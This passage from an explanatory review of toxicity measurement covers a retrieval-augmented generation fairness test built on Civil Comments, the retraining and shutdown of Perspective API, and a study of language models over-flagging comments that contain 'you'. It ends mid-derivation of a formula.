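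## Toxicity of retrieved documents: a fairness test built on Civil Comments

Many AI systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a retriever searches a collection for the documents closest to the user's query and adds them to the prompt before a language model writes the answer. This gives the model information it didn't learn in training and reduces the number of facts it invents, but the retriever's choice of documents can also bias the answer.

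In *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Oliveira, Silva and Fontão (2025) looked for this kind of bias by adding demographic descriptions to queries and counting the toxic documents retrieved. Civil Comments supplied both the documents and their toxicity labels, so the test needs no toxicity classifier and avoids a classifier's errors. But a change in toxicity still counts as a sign of bias.

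### How the test works

The 100 starting texts, many of them like short product reviews, came from *METAL* (Hyun, Guo and Babar, 2023), a framework for testing language models. METAL uses metamorphic testing, in which a tester changes an input in a way that should not matter and checks whether the output changes, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer. Under METAL's fairness rule, a model should give the same output for the same text whatever the user's demographic group.

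Oliveira and colleagues created 2,100 pairs of original and altered queries by adding 21 demographic descriptions, one at a time, to the start of each text. The descriptions covered race, gender, sexual orientation and age. The document store held 140,568 comments, a tenth of those left after cleaning.

The retriever turned every query and comment into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It returned the four comments whose embeddings were closest to the query's. If it returned a different number of comments with toxic gold labels for the original query than for the altered one, the pair counted as a violation.

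For example, suppose the review "Didn't work" retrieves four harmless comments. When a description is added in front of the review, the retriever replaces two of those comments, and one of the new ones is toxic. The number of toxic comments has risen from 0 to 1, which is a violation. A fall from 3 to 0 is also a violation, even though the retrieved comments have become less toxic. If one toxic comment replaces another, the number stays the same and the test records no violation.

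Three small language models then received the retrieved comments in the prompt and classified the sentiment of each text as positive, negative or neutral. A change in this classification counted as a second kind of violation.

### The results and the number of descriptions

The toxic count changed in 599 of the 2,100 pairs, or 28.5%. Descriptions of race caused 47% of these changes. The sentiment answer changed in 30.2% of pairs for Llama-3.2-3B, 18.0% for Mistral-7B and 33.0% for Nemotron-8B. Oliveira and colleagues concluded that the retriever acts as a biased filter, that racial terms are its main problem, and that bias in retrieval is the main cause of the changed answers.

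A longer version of the study, Oliveira, Vergilio and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Fairness Testing of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, puts the number of violations at 612 and gives the number of descriptions in each category:

| Category | Descriptions | Share of all descriptions | Share of violations | Pairs in which the toxic count changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 10 | 48% | 47% | 28.8% |
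| Sexual orientation | 5 | 24% | 29% | 35.6% |
| Gender | 3 | 14% | 13% | 27.3% |
| Age | 3 | 14% | 10% | 21.3% |

Descriptions of race accounted for almost half the violations because they made up almost half of all descriptions. Descriptions of sexual orientation changed the toxic count most often per pair. The 2026 version acknowledges this reversal, but still recommends testing racial terms first and reports a hierarchy with race at the top.

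It also gives rates for single terms, which range from 17% for "elderly" to 42% for "gay". "Transgender" (40%) and "bisexual" (38%) have the next highest rates, while "straight" has a rate of 25%. Each rate is based on 100 texts, so its margin of error is between 7 and 10 percentage points. The rates are precise enough to distinguish "gay" from "elderly" but not to rank terms with similar rates.

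### How often the toxic count would change anyway

Any words added to a query can change which comments are closest to it. When the retriever replaces some comments, the number of toxic ones will sometimes change by chance, even if the new comments are no more toxic on average than the old ones.

An illustrative calculation shows how often. Suppose that 8% of comments are toxic, as in the corpus as a whole, and that the retriever replaces m of its four comments with others picked at random. The count stays the same only if the comments that leave and those that arrive include equally many toxic ones, so

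P(count changes) = 1 − Σ [C(m, k) · 0.08^k · 0.92^(m − k)]², summed over k from 0 to m

With two replacements, the chances of zero, one and two toxic comments are 0.846, 0.147 and 0.006. Their squares add up to 0.74, so the count changes 26% of the time. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for new comments that are toxic 28.4% of the time, the base rate Borkan and colleagues give for comments mentioning homosexual people.

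| Comments replaced, out of four | Count changes if 8% of new comments are toxic | Count changes if 28.4% of new comments are toxic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 32% |
| 2 | 26% | 51% |
| 3 | 35% | 62% |
| 4 | 42% | 70% |

Randomly replacing two or three comments would therefore produce about the observed rate of 29%. The 2025 study doesn't report how many comments changed. Judging by the overlap figures in the 2026 version, adding a description changed at least half of the five retrieved passages on average in a later test on Wikipedia.

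The calculation is rough because retrieved comments aren't random draws. If comments on one subject tend to be toxic together, the count would change less often than the table shows. If more than 8% of the retrieved comments are toxic, it would change more often.

### A retriever that stays on topic

The last column of the table shows what to expect from a retriever that works correctly. Someone who adds the word "gay" to a query will get more comments about gay people, and in this corpus those comments are toxic more often than average. Four random comments contain 0.3 toxic ones on average, while four that mention homosexual people contain 1.1. A retriever can therefore produce this difference without favoring toxic comments.

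Short queries probably make the effect stronger. "Didn't work" doesn't indicate a topic, so a demographic description in front of it may supply most of the meaning that the retriever has to match. In one example from the 2026 version, adding "biracial" to "The media could not be loaded" raised the number of toxic comments from zero to three.

However, topic doesn't fully explain the results. Comments about heterosexual people are toxic 22.8% of the time, slightly more often than those about transgender people, yet "straight" changed the count far less often than "transgender". The retriever may have matched "straight" to comments that use the word in another sense, or it may treat the two groups differently. The published rates aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

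It is also unclear whether a retriever should return the same results when the group named in a query changes, since a search tool is supposed to respond to the words in the query. A review's sentiment, by contrast, should not depend on who wrote it, so it is reasonable to require the same answer from a language model whoever the reviewer is. Hyun and colleagues left information retrieval out of their fairness tests because they found it hard to establish that a changed result matters there.

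A topic effect can still do harm. If a customer mentions being gay in a product review and the system then gives the model insults about gay people, the customer may get worse service. A less biased retriever would find the same comments, so the remedy would be to remove the mention of being gay before searching, or to choose a better document store.

### Whether the toxic comments changed the answers

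If toxic documents caused the changed answers, answers should change more often when the toxic count changes. Counts in the 2026 version make it possible to check:

| Model | Answer changed when the toxic count changed | Answer changed when the toxic count stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27% | 32% |
| Mistral-7B | 22% | 16% |
| Nemotron-8B | 23% | 37% |

Only Mistral shows the expected pattern. For the other two models, answers changed less often when the toxic count changed. Across all three, 74% of the changed answers came from pairs with the same toxic count, slightly more than the 71% expected if changes in answers and counts were unrelated. The 2026 version reports the 74% figure, yet its conclusion attributes most changed answers to faults in retrieval.

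Retrieval could still affect the models' answers in ways that counting toxic comments doesn't capture. Adding the description "pansexual" before "Didn't work" changed which comments the retriever found, though none were toxic in either case, and all three models changed their answers. But the models also saw the description itself, so it could have changed their answers even if the comments had stayed the same. This is more plausible because, as Oliveira and colleagues note, METAL found comparable violation rates for language models without a retriever.

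Some answers were also unstable from the start. Before anyone added a description, Llama rated "The media could not be loaded" positive, Mistral rated it negative and Nemotron rated it neutral. The text has no clear sentiment, so almost any added words might change the answer. The models' output was also partly random, though the settings kept the randomness low. Running the same query several times would have shown how often a model's answer changed even without added words.

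### The Retriever Robustness Score

Oliveira and colleagues also propose a score for how much the retrieved documents change. It pairs each of the four original comments with one of the four new ones so that the total distance between the embeddings is as small as possible. The score then adds two parts:

Score = mean distance within the pairs + share of pairs whose toxicity labels differ

The distance between two embeddings with cosine similarity c is √(2 − 2c), which is 0 for identical comments. Suppose two comments stay the same and the retriever replaces the other two with comments whose cosine similarity to the old ones is 0.5. The distances are 0, 0, 1 and 1, with a mean of 0.5. If one of the four pairs has different labels, the second part is 0.25 and the score is 0.75.

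In the study, scores up to 0.63 count as high robustness, scores above that and up to 1.31 as moderate, and higher scores as low robustness with a high risk of bias. These cut-offs are the lower and upper quartiles of the 2,100 scores, so about a quarter of the pairs had to fall into the worst band, however stable the retriever was. The bands can rank pairs within this experiment but can't show that the retriever is bad.

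Two of the published figures also need correcting. The 2025 paper gives 0.9749 and 1.3089 as the median and upper quartile of the full score. It gives the same two numbers for the distance, which is the first part of the score, with 0.9749 as the lower quartile among pairs whose answer changed and 1.3089 as the upper quartile among pairs whose answer did not. Two matches to four decimal places are very unlikely to be a coincidence. For Nemotron, at least, 0.9749 can't be the lower quartile of the distance among changed answers, because the full score is never smaller than the distance, and the 2026 version gives the full score a median of only 0.936 among those answers.

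The 2026 version tests how well the score separates changed from unchanged answers. The AUC was 0.56 for Llama, 0.57 for Mistral and 0.44 for Nemotron, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Nemotron's answers tended to change less often when the score was higher. Oliveira and colleagues advise users to calibrate the score for each model, but even the two higher AUCs are too close to 0.5 to support a decision about any single query.

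### The case for toxicity as a proxy

In their 2025 paper, Oliveira and colleagues list their use of toxicity among the threats to validity, because the method assumes that changes in toxicity indicate bias, "which may not hold in all contexts". They defend the choice by arguing that toxicity is a well-established proxy for biased content and that the labels are objective and already available.

Wide use of a proxy doesn't show that it works for a new purpose, and the earlier uses had the problems described in previous sections. One advantage of the labels is that they existed before the experiment, so the researchers could not adjust them to suit a result. But they are objective only in that sense. They come from small panels answering a personal question, and they don't record whom a comment attacks. The study also repeats the common error that ten people rated each comment.

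The 2026 version no longer lists this threat. It describes its violation rates as lower bounds on how sensitive the system is to demographic information. But the rates could just as well be too high, because there is no comparison to neutral phrases and part of each rate may come from sensitivity to any added words.

### A design that could separate topic, instability and bias

The study's largest gap is that it has no control phrase. Researchers could add descriptions such as "left-handed" or "a keen gardener" to the same 100 texts and record how often the toxic count changes. If the rate were 27% for these and 29% for demographic descriptions, most of the reported bias would be ordinary instability. METAL already includes a function that adds random words to a text, so adding this control test would take little work. A third set of phrases, such as "a landlord" or "a gun owner", could show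 how much a heated topic changes the count when no demographic group is involved.

The next step would be to compare the toxic comments that the retriever picks with those available to it. Let a be the share of retrieved comments that mention the group, b_g the toxic share of all comments in the store that mention it, and b the toxic share of the other comments. Let s be the difference between the toxic share of the retrieved comments about the group and b_g. If a neutral phrase retrieves no comments about the group, and the other retrieved comments are toxic at the rate b, then the demographic description raises the toxic share by

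a(b_g − b) + a · s

The first term is the effect of topic, and the second is the retriever's tendency to pick toxic comments within the topic, which is much closer to what people would call bias in a retriever. Suppose half the retrieved comments mention gay people, with b_g at 28.4% and b at 8%. Topic then adds 10.2 percentage points. If 34.4% of the retrieved comments about gay people are toxic, s is 6 points and the retriever's tendency to pick toxic comments adds another 3.

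To measure these quantities, researchers could build the store from the 448,000 comments that raters checked for identity mentions. They should also compare comments of similar length. Toxic comments tend to be short, so if short queries favour short comments, s could be positive for every group.

To find out why an answer changed, researchers have to alter one part of the system at a time. They could give the description only to the retriever, only to the language model, to both, or to neither. They would also need a run without retrieval. *The Other Side of the Coin* (2025) includes such a run in its comparison of retrievers. Higher scores in the table mean less fair results.

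| Model | No retrieval | BM25 (matches keywords) | Contriever (matches embeddings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.023 | 0.167 | 0.431 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.320 | 0.356 |

For the small Llama model, adding a retriever made the results much less fair, and the type of retriever mattered a great deal. For Mistral, most of the unfairness was present even without retrieved documents. The two models had roughly similar results with Contriever, so someone who saw only those results might blame the retriever for the unfairness in both.

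The analysis should also treat the 100 texts, rather than the 2,100 pairs, as the independent units. The test compares all 21 versions of a text with the same original result, so one original query that happens to retrieve two toxic comments can produce many violations. The 2026 version's confidence interval for the overall rate, 27.2% to 31.1%, does not account for this dependence and is probably too narrow.

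### The same retriever on Wikipedia

The 2026 version adds a test that doesn't use toxicity. Oliveira and colleagues added the same descriptions to the start of 99 open questions and retrieved five passages for each from a store of 129,389 Wikipedia passages. They measured the overlap between the original and new results with the Jaccard index, the number of passages in both sets divided by the number in either. If three of five passages stay the same, the index is 3/7, or 0.43.

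The average was 0.20 for race, 0.28 for sexual orientation, 0.40 for gender and 0.55 for age. Racial terms disturbed retrieval most in this test, but not in the toxicity test. The 2026 version treats the two rankings as the same, but for Civil Comments they match only on the raw counts.

Reading the answers revealed failures that a toxicity label would miss. Asked "What's a total waste of money yet people still pay for?", Nemotron named Amway, a direct-selling company. With "Hispanic" added to the question, it answered with a passage about promoting the term "Hispán" as a move towards assimilation. The answer contains no insult, but it presents something connected with Hispanic identity as a waste of money.

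The team also tried a second retrieval method, which reorders passages using links between them. Answers changed in 64.5% of cases with the ordinary retriever and 64.6% with the second. Oliveira and colleagues suspect the problem comes from the embeddings, which both methods share, but they could not test this because they used only one embedding model. The Wikipedia experiment had no neutral phrases either.

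### Measuring exposure and viewpoint

Other researchers measure bias in retrieval by who or what gets seen. Exposure measures account for people reading the top of a list more than the bottom. One of them, rND, compares a group's share of the first few results with its share of the whole list, and gives more weight to differences near the top. If women wrote half of 20 articles but only one of the first five, the gap at that point is 30 percentage points. rND measures unequal visibility directly, but someone has to label every document by group.

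Ziems, Held and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval*, propose DUO, a measure of viewpoint balance that needs no human labels. A language model writes articles for both sides of a debate question. The method uses the articles' embeddings to find the direction in which the two sides differ most, and places each retrieved document along it. DUO then measures how varied the documents' positions are at each point in the ranking, again giving the top more weight. The score is 0 for the most balanced order and 1 for the least balanced.

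The team tested DUO in two ways. First, 124 embedding models sorted articles whose side was already known, with accuracies between 73% and 95%. Second, in an experiment with human readers, DUO helped predict how far a list of search results would shift people's opinions, provided they clicked on at least one result. There is no comparable evidence that violations of the toxicity test affect anyone.

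In the same study, 32,000 machine-written articles take strong positions on controversial questions, yet OpenAI's moderation tool scored none of them above 0.09 for hate or harassment. A search engine could therefore return only the articles on one side of every debate and still have a toxic count of zero.

DUO assumes that a question has two sides that deserve balance, which suits a debate about capitalism better than a question with a factual answer. It also does not measure how a list treats a demographic group, unless the debate is about that group.

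### Measuring the effect on answers

In a RAG system, the user may never see the retrieved documents. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that what matters is how the documents affect the answer, and that equal exposure is the wrong goal.

Each of their questions has two equally good answers. In the gender test, for example, a question names an occupation and offers as answers a man and a woman who both held it. The researchers controlled whether the document at each position in the prompt was about a man or a woman, and recorded how often the model picked each candidate. Because they set the mix of documents, a change in the model's answers is much better evidence that retrieval had an effect than it is in the Civil Comments test.

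They found that the lean of the answers, R, was close to a weighted sum of the lean of the documents at each position:

R ≈ Σ w_p · E_p, summed over every position p

Here E_p is how far the documents at position p favour one group across all the questions, and w_p is that position's influence on the model. The formula predicted the results for new mixes of documents in 17 of 24 settings. Each position mattered less as the number of documents grew, and some weights were negative, so a document favouring one group could push the answers slightly towards the other. Counting documents, toxic or not, ignores these differences between positions.

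The team then used the weights to choose relevant documents that would keep the answers balanced, which reduced the lean in most settings. However, *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites an evaluation across seven tasks that found a general trade-off between fair retrieval and the quality of results.

Because a refusal counts as favouring neither candidate, Zhao and colleagues advise also reporting the share of questions answered. Equal numbers of men and women are a sensible target only because both candidates fit each question. If a question had one right answer, a balanced system would often be wrong.

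## Perspective API's unannounced retraining and its closure

Researchers who compare toxicity scores from different dates assume that the classifier stayed the same. Jigsaw retrained Perspective often, partly to correct its biases, but users could not choose a version or see which one had produced a score. Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group and warned that it could not announce them all. The same texts could therefore receive lower scores at a later date.

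### The same prompts, scored twice

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured how much Perspective's scores had changed. RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 web sentences, came with Perspective scores from before September 2020. The team had Perspective rescore the same texts in February 2023.

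| | Published scores | Scores from February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Non-toxic prompts | 77,272 | 87,475 |
| Average score of the prompts | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Whole sentences scoring 0.75 or more | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

The paper reports a 49% fall in toxic prompts, though its own counts imply 46%. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic.

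Many of these changes were corrections. The score for "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" dropped from 0.87 to 0.01 ("semen" is Indonesian for cement), and the score for "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" dropped from 0.84 to 0.11. The largest increases were for prompts with swear words that the older version had missed, many of them compounds or unusual spellings.

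The words "black", "white" and "sex" were common in the prompts that lost the toxic label. The team showed this with a word cloud, which doesn't indicate whether prompts with these words changed more often than others. If they did, the update also changed the results of any comparison between racial groups.

### A smaller gap without a fairer model

When the texts stay the same, so does their base rate p. The formula from the first section then gives the change in the flag rate as

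q_new − q_old = p(TPR_new − TPR_old) + (1 − p)(FPR_new − FPR_old)

Both terms come from the classifier. In the first section's example, 3% of the texts about each group were toxic, and the classifier wrongly flagged 8% of harmless texts about group a and 2% of those about group b. If retraining lowers the rate for group a from 8% to 3% and changes nothing else, the gap in flag rates shrinks from 5.8 percentage points to 1.0. A developer who updated a chatbot between the two measurements could credit the update with removing five sixths of the bias, even if the chatbot's replies had not changed.

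Scoring the old and new replies on the same day would prevent this mistake. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend this and ask researchers to publish their models' outputs with the date of scoring. For benchmarks that keep adding models, they suggest scoring a fixed control set of texts each time a model is added. If the control set's scores have changed, the older models need rescoring too.

### Old and new scores in one ranking

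HELM, the benchmark discussed in earlier sections, had no such control. Each model kept the scores it got when it joined. In April 2023, less than six months after HELM's launch, Pozzobon's team rescored the text that its 37 models had written. The share of flagged continuations changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. In these examples, rank 1 is the least toxic model:

| Model | Share flagged, original | Share flagged, rescored | Original rank | New rank |
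|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-curie-001 | 10.7% | 9.0% | 35 | 23 |
| OpenAI text-babbage-001 | 10.4% | 9.5% | 32 | 27 |
| Anthropic stanford-online-all-v4-s3 | 9.3% | 9.5% | 26 | 31 |
| OpenAI text-davinci-002 | 10.1% | 10.1% | 31 | 34 |

Text-davinci-002 dropped three places without any change in its own result. The least toxic models, mostly from Cohere, where the researchers worked, hardly moved.

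The ranks changed so much partly because the models had similar scores. After the rescoring, the twelve models ranked 23rd to 34th were within 1.1 percentage points of one another. HELM used five continuations for each of 1,000 prompts. Even if these 5,000 texts were independent, a result of 10% would have a margin of error of about 0.8 points, so the order of these models was already unreliable before the update.

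HELM also counts identical toxic continuations of a prompt only once but still divides by five, so a repetitive model can look less toxic than a varied one. A model that writes the same toxic sentence five times gets 20% for that prompt, while one that writes five different toxic sentences gets 100%.

Research on detoxification had a similar problem with old scores. The paper that introduced UDDIA, a method for reducing both toxicity and bias while a model writes, compared it with older methods using scores from an earlier paper. A few months after publication, Perspective gave the same UDDIA texts an expected maximum toxicity of 23.6%, down from 33.2%. The older methods' scores also fell, and UDDIA compared less favorably with them than it had in the original paper.

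Many researchers also scored their models' continuations with the current version of Perspective but kept the 2020 labels that divide the prompts into toxic and non-toxic. Pozzobon and colleagues call this incorrect because it mixes two versions of the classifier in one experiment. When they rescored the prompts too, the models looked more toxic, especially on toxic prompts.

Regrouping the prompts can raise the average scores for both toxic and non-toxic prompts, even if every continuation keeps the same score. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 prompts, both versions label 10,000 as toxic, and the continuations of these prompts score 0.7 on average. Only the old version labels another 10,000 as toxic, and their continuations average 0.4. Both versions label the remaining 80,000 as non-toxic, and their continuations average 0.3. The average for toxic prompts is then 0.55 under the old labels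 and 0.70 under the new ones, while the average for non-toxic prompts rises from 0.30 to 0.31.

### Why a score of 0.9 doesn't mean nine readers in ten

Even without retraining, the scores are hard to interpret. According to Perspective's documentation, a score of 0.8 meant that 8 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) still describes the score as the probability that a reader would find a text toxic.

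Hartmann and colleagues reject this reading, as the first section mentioned, because Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set of comments that was half toxic and half not. Suppose that the scores were perfectly calibrated on that set, so that 90% of the comments scoring 0.9 were toxic. In a collection with base rate p, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a text with score s is toxic:

P(toxic | s) = s · p / ( s · p + (1 − s)(1 − p) )

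At a score of 0.9, the balanced set has nine toxic comments for every harmless one. In a collection where 8% of comments are toxic, harmless comments are 11.5 times as common as toxic ones, so the ratio becomes 9 to 11.5 and the chance that a comment with this score is toxic is 44%. The table gives the results for three base rates. The last two are the rates in Civil Comments as a whole and in its comments that mention homosexual people.

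| Score | Base rate 3% | Base rate 8% | Base rate 28.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 8% | 28% |
| 0.7 | 7% | 17% | 48% |
| 0.9 | 22% | 44% | 78% |
| 0.99 | 75% | 90% | 98% |

A comment with a score of 0.7 would have a 17% chance of being toxic among comments in general and a 48% chance among comments about homosexual people. This assumes that toxic comments have the same distribution of scores in every collection, and that harmless comments do too. Earlier sections showed that this is not quite true.

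The corrected figure still isn't the share of readers who would object. Suppose ten comments score 0.9 and four of them have a toxic gold label. Everyone might object to those four and nobody to the other six, or opinion might be divided on all ten. The score would be the same in both cases.

### What 241 papers used Perspective for

Despite these problems, Perspective became the standard tool in several fields. The 2026 review by Hartmann and colleagues sorts 241 papers by their main use of it:

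| Use | Papers |
|---|---|
| Baseline in tests of toxicity or hate speech classifiers | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring online discussion in social science | 50 |
| Filtering training data | 29 |
| Critiques of Perspective | 18 |

The true number is probably higher, because the team couldn't get 57 of the papers it wanted to check. Nogara and colleagues counted over 1,400 documents on Google Scholar that mentioned Perspective by January 2024, though many of these may not have used it.

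Hartmann and colleagues say Perspective was popular because it was free and fast, covered 18 languages and came from a Google company. According to Jigsaw, it was handling 500 million requests a day by 2021. After RealToxicityPrompts and HELM adopted it, other researchers needed it to compare their results with published ones.

The review argues that nobody had validated Perspective for this role. The 83 papers that tested it measured its agreement with the labels of some dataset. When those labels were for hate speech or offensive language, the test showed how well Perspective tracked a concept other than toxicity. Toxicity labels usually came from the same rating scheme as Perspective's training data, so agreement with them showed mainly that the model had learned the scheme.

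Some researchers checked Perspective's scores independently. Gehman's and Welbl's teams, for example, compared them with human judgements, but both found problems with the scores for machine-written text, which is the kind of text the 61 evaluation papers used Perspective to score.

Hartmann and colleagues also cite a finding that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit missing from its documentation. Chatbot replies are often much longer. If an update made a chatbot open every reply with a polite paragraph, its toxicity scores could fall even if the rest of each reply stayed just as hostile.

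### One service as labeller, filter and grader

Developers also used Perspective at several stages of building the same systems. They used it to label training data for other classifiers, to remove text from language models' training data, and then to score the results. In RealToxicityPrompts, for example, Perspective's scores determined which sentences entered the collection, which prompts counted as toxic and how each model was rated.

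This circularity gives systems better scores for sharing Perspective's errors. Suppose Perspective wrongly labels 50 harmless texts about gay people as toxic. A new classifier that correctly labels all 50 as harmless will appear to make 50 mistakes, while one that has learned to copy Perspective will appear to make none. Filtering with Perspective hides its errors in a similar way, as the section on detoxification showed.

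The review assigns each paper one use, so its counts can't show how many language models Perspective both filtered and graded. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their argument about this circularity rests on qualitative evidence, and they leave the measurement to later work.

Perspective's long list of known faults doesn't show that it was worse than services that outsiders can't inspect. Hartmann and colleagues say they may have overlooked uses in which it worked well. Their review cites a 2025 test on tweets from a single day, in which Perspective was very poor at detecting hate speech but still better than academic models.

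### What the closure makes impossible

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will stay in service until 31 December 2026. Jigsaw set February 2026 as the deadline for requesting access or higher quotas, and it offers no direct help with moving to another tool. It says it is closing Perspective because AI capabilities have evolved, demand for a separate toxicity tool has fallen and its own mission has changed.

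Even in 2023, nobody could reproduce the 2020 scores, because the older versions were unavailable. After the closure, researchers also won't be able to score old and new texts together, the remedy that Pozzobon and colleagues recommended. The developer of a language model released in 2027 won't be able to get a Perspective score for it, or compare it fairly with models that have one.

Some doubtful findings will also become harder to check once Perspective closes. Nogara and colleagues mention a study that found German and Portuguese Telegram messages about the QAnon conspiracy theory more toxic than English ones. Their results suggest that Perspective inflated the German scores. Until the closure, researchers can translate the messages and compare the scores, as Nogara's team did with tweets.

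Software that relies on Perspective will need changes too. The documentation of garak, a tool for finding weaknesses in language models, lists an insult detector that sends text to Perspective. In the thread *Discourse Google Perspective API*, about a plugin for the forum software Discourse, users who ask about the closure are advised to switch to using a language model for moderation.

### An archive of 5.9 million scores

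To preserve some of the evidence, Hartmann and colleagues scored 77 public datasets between May and August 2026 and released the results. The archive has six scores for each of 5,897,618 texts. About a third of the texts come from Civil Comments, and others come from RealToxicityPrompts and Dixon's sentence templates. The team recorded the time of each query because Perspective gave no version number.

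Civil Comments has human toxicity labels and identity labels, so researchers can still calculate the error rates of Perspective's final version for comments about each group. They could use these rates to correct a study whose texts were scored in the same months, but not one from 2020. Even for a recent study, the rates may be too low if its texts come from another source, because Perspective does unusually well on Civil Comments.

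The archive contains record numbers and scores but not the texts. Users have to get those from the original datasets, and some social media posts may no longer be available. The archive also can't provide scores for new sentences. Someone could train a model on the archived scores to imitate Perspective, but the model would also learn Perspective's errors. Hartmann and colleagues advise using the archive only as a fixed reference for historical comparisons.

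One such use is to match a new classifier to Perspective by choosing a threshold at which both flag the same share of the archived texts. This would not make their results on bias comparable, because both might flag 6% of all texts while Perspective flags 20% of those about gay people and the new classifier flags 12%. Researchers would have to compare the two classifiers separately for each group.

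### Why the available successors fall short

Hartmann and colleagues list ten requirements for a successor. Two of the most basic are reproducibility, meaning users can cite and rerun a fixed version, and validity, meaning the developer states what the tool measures and where it stops working. They conclude that no available classifier meets both.

Detoxify is an open classifier that covers seven languages. It was trained on Jigsaw's competition data and inherits Jigsaw's unclear definition of toxicity. Its documentation warns that it treats profanity as toxic regardless of the writer's tone or intent. But anyone can save a copy of the model and rerun it years later, which was never possible with Perspective.

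OpenAI's moderation service is free and sorts text into 13 fixed categories. Users reach it through a name that always points to the latest model, so OpenAI can replace the model without users noticing. A researcher who switches from Perspective to this service still relies on one company's changing product.

Open guard models, such as Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, take a written definition of harmful content as part of their input. This makes the definition explicit, but researchers who write different definitions are measuring different things. According to the review, people track prompts no more carefully than they tracked model versions. Researchers can fix the tracking problem themselves by publishing the prompt and the exact model. They would still need evidence that the scores match human judgements under that definition and that the errors are similar for each group.

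General-purpose language models can change even more between versions. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that essay-grading severity shifted in all five version changes it tested. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus rated the same 24 research papers after being told that about 30% of submissions are accepted. The older version accepted 92% of the papers and the newer one 12%. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) cites Perspective's retraining as a reason to monitor moderation systems continuously.

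Some of the requirements also conflict. A classifier that accounts for who is speaking to whom could distinguish a reclaimed slur from an attack, but it would need personal data about the people involved. Publishing the raters' demographics would help researchers trace biases, but could reveal the identities of raters from small minorities.

In 2022, Meta handed Dynabench, a platform for testing language models, to the non-profit MLCommons instead of closing it. Hartmann and colleagues ask Jigsaw to consider doing the same with Perspective, or at least to release its models and rating guidelines. Researchers could use the models to rerun studies that relied on those versions. The guidelines would show what Jigsaw told its raters to do, which could help explain some of the biases.

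## Language models as toxicity raters, and the word "you"

With Perspective closing, many researchers will ask a general-purpose language model to rate toxicity instead. These models can follow written instructions, so researchers can give them the same question that human raters answered. In October 2026, Yue and Vance tested whether the models' answers lead to the same conclusions as the raters'.

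The study used 1,251,487 Civil Comments from 270,967 reply threads. Raters had rated 7.6% of these comments toxic. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 answered the raters' four-option question about every comment. Six other models labelled either the whole set or a sample of about 60,000 comments. Like the raters, the models saw each comment without the one it replied to.

Haiku flagged 22.3% of the comments, about three times as many as the raters did. Many of the extra flags were on comments that address another person. Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". The table shows how often different raters flagged comments with a non-toxic gold label. Second-person words are "you", "your", "yourself" and similar forms.

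| Rater | No second-person words | Four or more |
|---|---|---|
| One human rater | 5.9% | 10.0% |
| Detoxify | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.1% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16.5% | 51.5% |

The pattern held among comments of similar length, and also among those in which no rater had found toxicity or any subtype such as an insult, where Haiku's flag rate rose from 8.3% to 42.9%. These checks matter because comments full of "you" might be longer or ruder than others. A few of the flags in the second group look right. For example, no rater called "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" toxic, but many readers would.

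### A rise that the raters did not find

Researchers have long asked whether online discussions become more toxic as replies accumulate. Yue and Vance measured how much the share of comments labeled toxic changes with each level of reply depth, where the comment that starts a thread has depth 0 and a reply to it has depth 1. The share falls by 0.12 percentage points per level under the raters' labels but rises by 0.93 points under Haiku's, a total increase of 4.7 points by the fifth level.

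Among non-toxic comments, 23% of those that start a thread contain a second-person word such as "you", compared with 61% of those six or more replies down. A model that over-flags "you" will therefore over-flag deep replies. When the team compared only comments with the same number of second-person words, the difference between Haiku's trend and the raters' almost disappeared.

People who write "you" may also ask more questions or disagree more, so this comparison doesn't prove that the word itself causes the flags. To test this, the team used a fixed rule to change "you" to "they" or "them" in 24,116 comments, and had Haiku rate both versions. The false rise, meaning Haiku's trend minus the raters' trend, fell by two thirds, from 1.23 points per level to 0.40. Sonnet's fell by 73%. Changing "they" to "you" in harmless deep replies raised Haiku's flag rate from 9.8% to 14.6%.

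The rule produced some clumsy sentences, such as "I bet them're wrong". To rule out bad grammar as the explanation, the team had Sonnet paraphrase harmless deep replies in two ways. Haiku flagged 26.7% of the paraphrases that kept "you" and 18.1% of those in the third person. Some of the drop in flags could still be correct, because an insult to someone's face may be more toxic than the same remark about an absent person, and no human rated the rewritten comments.

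Obvious fixes to the prompt increased the false rise. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not toxic in itself added 0.26 points per level, and letting it reason at length before answering added 0.83. Showing it the preceding comment also increased the false rise. A stricter threshold helped more, and the false rise was 0.39 when Haiku rated comments from 0 to 100 and the team flagged only as many as the raters had.

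### Errors that shrink a difference and errors that create one

Yue and Vance also prove a general result about such comparisons. Let Z_i be 1 if the raters call comment i toxic and 0 otherwise, and let Y_i be 1 if the model flags it. Many comparisons are weighted sums of these labels, with weights that add up to zero:

L(Z) = Σ w_i · Z_i

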